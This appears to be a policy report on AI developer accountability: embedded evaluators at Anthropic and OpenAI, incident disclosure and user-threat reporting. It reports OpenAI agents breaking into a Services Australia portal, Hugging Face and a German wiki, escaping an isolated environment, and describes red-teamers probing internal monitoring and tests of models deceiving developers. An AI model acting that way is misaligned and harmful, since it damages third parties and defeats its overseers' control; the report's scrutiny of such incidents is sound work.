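On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that in negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, but that Anthropic had recently become more open.

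Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November. The difference is clearest between METR's position at Anthropic and the position at OpenAI of Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six METR employees with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
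| **What it may see** | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour |
| **What the company may withhold** | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that OpenAI says is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or protected intellectual property |
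| **Whom it may speak to** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; if others approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| **What it may publish** | Its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, without an Anthropic veto | Two reports, but nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
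| **Redactions** | Anthropic can require them in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can dispute them publicly | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, where an evaluator needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is at an early stage. In September, Anthropic promised Accenture's specialists access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

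METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within agreed limits. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that this assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour. Transluce, a research laboratory, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

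Anthropic's terms with METR come close to the September promise. The main exception is model architecture, which matters because some new designs may let models reason without writing their steps where people can read them. Anthropic makes this exception because it fears leaks, since its evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic therefore decides when METR sees what may be the most relevant evidence.

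OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's September promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the choice of evaluators good but agrees that the programme does not meet the promise. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the promise and instead cited the White House Accord, which calls only for an independent auditor.

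Apollo's assignment shows why access to staff matters. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developer, that models do not do this even under strong tests, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo can learn a lot about the first two from records. On the third, the person who knows most may be an engineer who once saw a model do something odd and never filed a report.

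If that engineer is not on OpenAI's list, Apollo has to involve the company before it can discuss the matter with her properly. If she is on the list and mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo still cannot publish this unless it finds proof elsewhere or OpenAI attests to it. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to provide an attestation and explain how that limited its conclusions, but readers might never learn that the system had been off.

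OpenAI has reasons for such rules. Staff can be mistaken, and an attestation makes the company responsible for a statement's accuracy. Evaluators with access to several developers are also an obvious target for spies. METR reported two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, although METR believed no sensitive information was lost. These risks justify secure computers and limits on what evaluators may take home, but they are a weaker reason to restrict which employees may answer questions in OpenAI's offices.

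### Staff who talk to evaluators

Permission to talk also means little if employees fear for their jobs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's team after the Hugging Face incident.

The dismissals followed a 1 September article in The Information about an unreleased design feature of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. The Wall Street Journal reports that security officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt,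 whom METR has since hired, denies giving the news site confidential information.

On the day of the dismissals, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information in work that partly involved an outside evaluator (AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). On 9 October its research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published, and said the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI, which generally keeps employment matters private, did not describe the breach.

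The researchers deny leaking anything. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason he was given for his firing, and never in writing, was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised his contact with Greenblatt, and that he had taken company secrets out of a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable before sharing it with him.

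Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it, though she had asked it to. She also said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company may dismiss staff who leak its designs, and privacy may prevent it from explaining why. But OpenAI has made a serious accusation without giving outsiders a way to check it, and the people it accuses include the man who dealt with its evaluators.

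The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's motive. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak and Wang both have an interest in this account, but an employee who knows only the public facts would have reason to be careful. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the three researchers also asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

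The list of approved staff in Apollo's terms is one answer to that request. Staff on the list know they may talk, which protects them to some extent, but everyone else has reason to be careful. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. In a proposal published a month earlier, METR said developers should allow private interviews with staff.

California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with power to act, but it does not list private evaluators. An engineer would therefore have firmer protection if she took her concerns to the state than if she told a METR employee working alongside her.

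### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic says an evaluator should own no shares in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this standard. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need fees from Anthropic or OpenAI. But it needs their permission to test unreleased models, and without that access it could do much less of its most useful work. A developer could therefore punish a harsh report by letting an agreement expire.

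Personal ties are harder to avoid because the field is small. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is on the board of OpenAI's foundation. In most professions, such a tie would count as a conflict of interest that should be disclosed, though it doesn't show that METR is lenient.

Accenture fits Anthropic's rule less well. It earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in embedded evaluation and related work. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture would have to publish bad news about a product it sells.

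The evidence on Goodfire's independence is mixed. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which suggests that it values its independence. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was an early investor. Goodfire's findings could therefore draw suspicion whether or not they favored OpenAI.

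### Did OpenAI owe anyone more?

OpenAI's defenders can reply that it did not have to admit any evaluators. Mowshowitz, though critical, thinks people should be glad that credible evaluators are getting in when "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". According to NPR, OpenAI also argues that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. The company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time and help develop good practice.

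The reply about the law is largely correct. The EU's code of practice expects companies that sign it to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, with some exceptions, but it does not require them to put evaluators on the staff floor. But OpenAI was under political pressure. It had signed the White House Accord, and California sued it on the day OpenAI announced the programme. The lawsuit cannot have caused the contracts, because OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising them.

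No law required OpenAI to admit evaluators, which is a reason to give it credit, but that doesn't excuse Altman from keeping his own promise. He made it in September, when public alarm was high and Anthropic had just made the same offer. People who stopped asking for a law because of that promise got less than they were told to expect.

The absence of an agreed standard only partly excuses OpenAI's terms. In May, OpenAI itself had published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), advice that it hoped would inform standards. METR had described in July what a thorough investigation would need, and in October it proposed private interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. These were not agreed standards, but OpenAI could have compared its terms with them, and Anthropic had already accepted several more generous terms.

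Starting small can still be sensible, because even narrow access can reveal faults that the developer's staff have missed. OpenAI had tried a smaller pilot, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to get past its internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. In March a METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic and found weaknesses there too.

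The wider access at Anthropic is too recent to judge fully. On 5 November METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with AI systems doing AI research. NPR reports that the review alarmed people in the field about how close companies were to models that build their own successors, and that some called for new regulation. Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted that reaction, so an evaluator invited by a developer can still publish a report that is uncomfortable for the developer.

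But nobody has to act on such a report. Neither company's announced terms let an evaluator delay a release or order a repair, and the Accord leaves those decisions to the company's own directors. In Bovens's framework, METR and Apollo can obtain information and pass judgement, but consequences have to come from others, such as an attorney general who reads their reports or a customer who leaves.

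Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The shortage of people is easier to fix than the difference in authority. Bank examiners work for agencies that can demand any record and order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR works under a contract.

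### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Company auditors are in some ways a closer comparison than bank examiners, since auditors are private firms that the client pays. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002.

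The act let clients go on paying their auditors but changed much else about the relationship:

- **Choice:** A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, instead of the managers whose accounts it checks.
- **Other business:** An auditor may not sell many kinds of consulting to a company it audits.
- **Familiarity:** The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another after five years.
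- **Honesty:** Directors and officers may not mislead the auditor.
- **Inspection:** A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms and can punish them. Auditors had previously reviewed each other's work.

John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than a decade of research on the act in 2014. They found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but there was only weak evidence that the act was the cause, because the act applied to nearly all listed companies at once and left few for comparison.

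In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux made a better comparison, between foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and those in countries that did not. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls, and their clients manipulated their earnings less. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors work harder when someone checks them. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that these firms had done worse work than the firms that replaced them.

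The system still fails often. In 2023 PCAOB inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, a sample weighted toward riskier audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for at least part of its opinion. The inspectors were also open to capture. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, paid $50 million partly because former PCAOB employees it had hired obtained secret lists of the audits due for inspection.

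KPMG, Silicon Valley Bank's auditor, approved its accounts two weeks before the bank collapsed in March 2023. The bank also had 31 unresolved warnings from government supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had correctly identified much of the danger but had not forced the bank to deal with it in time. Evaluators of AI systems could likewise identify a danger without preventing it if developers can ignore their reports.

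METR does not depend on fees from the companies it evaluates, so in that respect it is more independent than KPMG. But KPMG has a power that METR lacks, because companies listed in the United States have to file audited accounts, and regulators will not normally accept them if a company hides so much that the auditor cannot form an opinion. A listed company that changes auditors must report the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreement over the accounts. If OpenAI withholds so much that Apollo can't reach a conclusion, Apollo can tell the public, but OpenAI may still release the model and could choose a different evaluator the following year.

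Developers could adopt some of these rules without a new law. The board committee that the Accord requires could choose the evaluators, and Anthropic could stop using evaluators that also sell its products. Developers could announce every change of evaluator and explain why they made it. Public inspection of the evaluators has the best evidence behind it, but it would need an agency with legal power over firms such as METR and Accenture, as the FRONTIER Act proposes for licensed verifiers.

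## Who is told when a safeguard fails or a user seems dangerous?

Embedded evaluators work for months on topics they have agreed with the developer. An agency needs to know much sooner if a model has broken into its website, as do the police if a user seems to be planning a shooting. Often only the developer knows about the break-in or the threat, and in most cases it decides whom to tell and when.

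### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal evaluation broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Some of the data it retrieved was not public. In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to build a timeline. The dates below are Australian. Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June because it was still that day in San Francisco.

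| Date (2026) | Days since access | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
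| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 23 September | 96 | The prime minister makes it public |
| 6 October | 109 | A parliamentary committee questions OpenAI |

OpenAI apparently didn't know about the break-in for most of the first 54 days. It discovered the break-in while searching old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then waited at least 29 days before telling the Australian government.

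Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

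The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. But Services Australia could not check this until it knew about the breach, and the vulnerable portal stayed online until 15 September. A two-line warning on 12 August might have let the agency act about a month earlier.

The government was also slow. OpenAI's email sat in the agency's inbox for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Meanwhile, a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Public agencies can also want to control bad news, so a duty to tell only the affected agency would not guarantee that the public found out.

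OpenAI has since changed its practice. Kwon said it would notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that it told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. These are improvements, but OpenAI set the new timetable itself and could relax it. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure.

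### Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

| Date (2026) | Days since access | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | 0–4 | OpenAI's agents are active in Hugging Face's systems until Hugging Face stops them |
| 16 July | 7 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI gets in touch |
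| 20 July | 11 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face again and realises that its own agents were the attackers |
| 21 July | 12 | OpenAI says so publicly |

The first dates come from Hugging Face's analysis, which the Washington Examiner describes in *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Willison (2026) records the contacts between the two companies in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Other accounts say OpenAI took ten days, because they count from the main attack on 11 July.

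OpenAI went public within about a day of connecting its agents to the Hugging Face breach, so its delay came from failing to notice what they had done. OpenAI (2026) says the company's security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but on Willison's timeline the company linked that activity to Hugging Face only after talking to the victim. By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Investigators therefore had a complaint about an unknown attacker while OpenAI held records that could have identified the attacker.

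OpenAI was less open about another group of its agents, which took over a German wiki in the spring. It confirmed that incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Of the three incidents, OpenAI was quickest to disclose the one at Hugging Face, which the victim had already made public.

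### Would a legal deadline have applied?

Laws on reporting AI incidents are new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports about general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September with SB 53.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law's text is on the legal database Counsel Stack.

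The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement.

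| | Medicare | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knew of its agents' role | By 12 August | 20 July |
| OpenAI told the victim | 10 September | By 21 July |
| Five days under the EU code would have ended | 17 August | 25 July |
| Fifteen days under SB 53 would have ended | 27 August | 4 August |
| Did the EU code apply? | Doubtful | Disputed |
| Did SB 53 apply? | Probably not | Probably not |

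Neither incident fits SB 53's main definitions. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs) describes autonomous cyberattacks as reportable, but an attack that injures nobody would normally have to cause more than $1 billion in damage to qualify.

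One category of incident requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California could argue that the Hugging Face incident qualified because the agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, but it would have to show both deception and the higher risk. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the incident to argue for stronger rules on sharing information.

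Lawyers disagree about the EU's rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the Act. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters points to an exemption for testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption may be harder to use for the Hugging Face incident than for the Medicare incident, because one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident had already been released. In the Medicare incident, the model was unreleased and the victim was outside the EU.

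OpenAI did tell the European Commission about Hugging Face before the company's role became public, according to an official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official said that Anthropic had done the same before disclosing its own models' break-ins. Later incidents went less smoothly:

- OpenAI filed a formal report on the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).
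- OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* asked the Commission about it. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). That was after the Hugging Face attack but shortly before OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident. In October, Euronews reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

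Even if both rules had applied, they might not have helped Services Australia. OpenAI would have had to report to officials in California and Brussels, not to the victim. SB 53 allows California to pass reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. It also exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so Australians could not have requested them.

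A deadline that starts on discovery also would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach other organisations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would deal with the delay in discovery. The law would also have to require developers to tell the victim directly, wherever the victim is, to deal with the delay in telling the victim.

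A developer might still delay a report because it fears a lawsuit. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But an injured company or a state could sue anyway, as California did over Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities".

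An automated system had flagged her messages, some of which described gun violence. OpenAI staff considered alerting Canadian police but decided not to, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The company later said her activity had not met its threshold for telling the police, which was credible or imminent planning (Castanet's *Should the federal government bring in stricter rules about artificial intelligence?*). She got around the ban by using a second account.

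Culture Minister Marc Miller called this "fundamentally a human error", because the software had flagged the user and people had decided not to report her. But the staff may have applied the company's rule correctly, since an attack eight months away is hard to call imminent. The rule, which nobody outside OpenAI had approved, allowed the company to ban a user it considered dangerous without telling the police.

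Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting, but the police could have compared the messages with anything else they knew about her, which OpenAI could not do. The ban only closed an account, which she could replace.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. By September it was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, had begun reviewing past cases and had strengthened its process for assessing threats, according to a government statement in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. It had also promised to direct users in distress to local services. The office of Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said it was too soon to call these measures sufficient.

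Canada's own response has mostly consisted of questions and lawsuits:

- **February 2026:** Four federal ministers met OpenAI representatives and said they were disappointed. Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation if the company did not change quickly.
- **April:** Solomon said the government had to see OpenAI's information before it could regulate. The Canadian AI Safety Institute was still negotiating what it would receive, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*.
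- **July:** British Columbia hired law firms on both sides of the border, as Hitchins (2026), in *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*, reports. By September the province, survivors and witnesses were suing OpenAI for negligence.
- **September:** Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that people and companies could be held accountable for what AI does.

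Canada also signed the voluntary Paris call. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that people could ask the families in Tumbler Ridge how well voluntary standards worked.

### A duty to report images and a choice about threats

Canadian privacy law allows but does not require a company to give personal information to the authorities if it believes there is a risk of significant harm (Global News, *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*). US federal law similarly allows communications providers to disclose messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it.

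A US provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. The Center, a private non-profit, passes reports to police forces around the world. A large provider that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

The law does not require providers to search for the material, partly because US courts might treat a company that searched under government orders as an agent of the state, and then exclude evidence it found without a warrant. Many companies search voluntarily, so even this mandatory system depends on how hard each one decides to look.

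The Center received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall that came partly from combining related reports. OpenAI sent it 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same period of 2024. ChatGPT also gained users and OpenAI expanded its checks, so abuse did not necessarily grow as much as the reports did. No equivalent centre collects companies' reports about threats of violence, so there is no comparable national total.

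Applying the same duty to threats would be difficult. Possessing these images is itself a crime, and software can recognise known images by comparing them with a database. A conversation about a shooting may come from a novelist, a frightened pupil or someone with a plan, and the words alone may be legal, so reviewers would have to predict what the person will do.

### The cost of silence and the cost of reporting everyone

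Setting the threshold for reporting users too high can lead to deaths, as it may have in Tumbler Ridge. But a low threshold would produce many false alarms, because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it.

Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning an attack. A filter catches 45 of the 50 but wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users, which produces about 50,000 false alarms. Reviewers clear 95% of the false alarms and keep 40 of the real cases. The police would get about 2,540 reports, more than 60 for each real attacker among them. These numbers are invented, but they show why careful human review matters even when the filter is very accurate.

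Too many reports can also hide the urgent ones. In 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory found that police were overwhelmed by reports of child abuse material, and that many reports lacked the information officers needed to decide which to investigate first. A police force that received thousands of vague warnings about chatbot users would have the same problem. If OpenAI had reported the messages to police in June 2025, its report would have been more useful than most, because staff had already read them and considered them serious enough to discuss.

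People who are wrongly reported can suffer too. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, cited the case when it argued against scanning private photos and messages.

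Michael Geist, an internet law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that he saw little difference between reporting chatbot conversations and having Google monitor people's emails. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, warned that mandatory reporting would add to the existing privacy problems of companies that hold large amounts of sensitive information. Geist's comparison is fair on privacy, but OpenAI was already monitoring conversations and its staff had already read this user's messages, so keeping them from the police protected her privacy only from the state.

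Therapists have faced a similar choice for decades. In 1969 a student in California told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The campus police briefly detained him and let him go, nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Many other states adopted similar rules.

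Laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients may have made people less safe. In a 2014 study comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped talking about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided treating patients who had them. Comparing states cannot rule out other causes, and chatbots differ from therapists, but users who expect a chatbot's developer to call the police also have a reason to hide violent thoughts.

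Canada's Supreme Court took a more flexible approach in 1999. It allowed a psychiatrist to break confidentiality where there was a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. "Imminent" did not have to mean within days, since a threat could be urgent even if the person meant to carry it out later. OpenAI's threshold also used the word "imminent", and reading it as the court did might have supported a report in June 2025.

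Therapists also have training, a licence and a regulator, and OpenAI's reviewers may have none of these. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatrist at McGill University, told Global News that the case showed the risk of letting AI developers decide for themselves which safety framework is appropriate. He also worried that people were turning to ChatGPT for mental health support, although it was not an approved health-care device.

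Suicide is a much larger part of the problem than planned attacks. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. In August it had said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Sending officers to even a small fraction of these people would be impractical and could be dangerous. About a fifth of the people US police have shot dead since 2015 had a known mental illness, according to The Washington Post's count. A crisis line or a local clinic is usually a better first contact for someone who threatens nobody else.

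A law could base the threshold for reporting threats of violence against others on how serious and specific the threat is, without requiring that an attack be imminent. Companies could send reports to a specialist centre instead of a local police station, so that trained staff could sort them first. The centre would need clear limits on how long it could keep reports that led to no further action.

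Someone outside the company should also examine the cases it decides not to report. A regulator could sample accounts that a developer had banned for violence and check whether its staff had made sensible decisions about which to report, without referring every user to the police. The regulator would need the power to see the company's records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but the company was challenging the order at the end of October, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

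## Who decides who may use the most capable models, and for what?

In a restricted release, a developer tries to prevent harm by choosing in advance who may use a model or some of its abilities, whereas it reports a dangerous user after noticing something wrong.

Developers have mostly chosen for themselves who may use AI models that can break into computers. Governments control access to some other dangerous things, such as anthrax bacteria. An American laboratory that wants to work with the bacteria must register with the federal government, and the FBI checks the people who will handle them.

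### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it would not sell it to the public. Anthropic claimed the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own, better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026).

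Anthropic published a 244-page document about the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first such document Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. Outsiders could read the test results, but few could repeat the tests.

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that defenders would have a head start over attackers. *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

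Anthropic picked these organisations itself. Starting with the makers of widely used software made sense, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. But the choice had commercial effects. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products that early access might improve. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the launch partners, could search its own private software for flaws while most of its rivals waited. These effects don't show that Anthropic chose badly, but a bank it left out had no public body to appeal to.

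Financial supervisors can press a bank to repair its systems faster, but they could not make Anthropic add a bank to its list. In April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about the new risk. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has reviewed firms' preparations.

Most governments also lacked access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had access and found that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Governments without access had to rely on such results and on Anthropic's own account. The EU could not yet compel the company to cooperate, because its enforcement powers over such models began only in August.

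Restricting access also works only if the developer can keep other people out. Later in April, reports emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*.

### Selling a model without all its abilities

In June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, while only selected customers could use Claude Mythos 5, which was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. If a Fable 5 user asked certain questions about cybersecurity or biology, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

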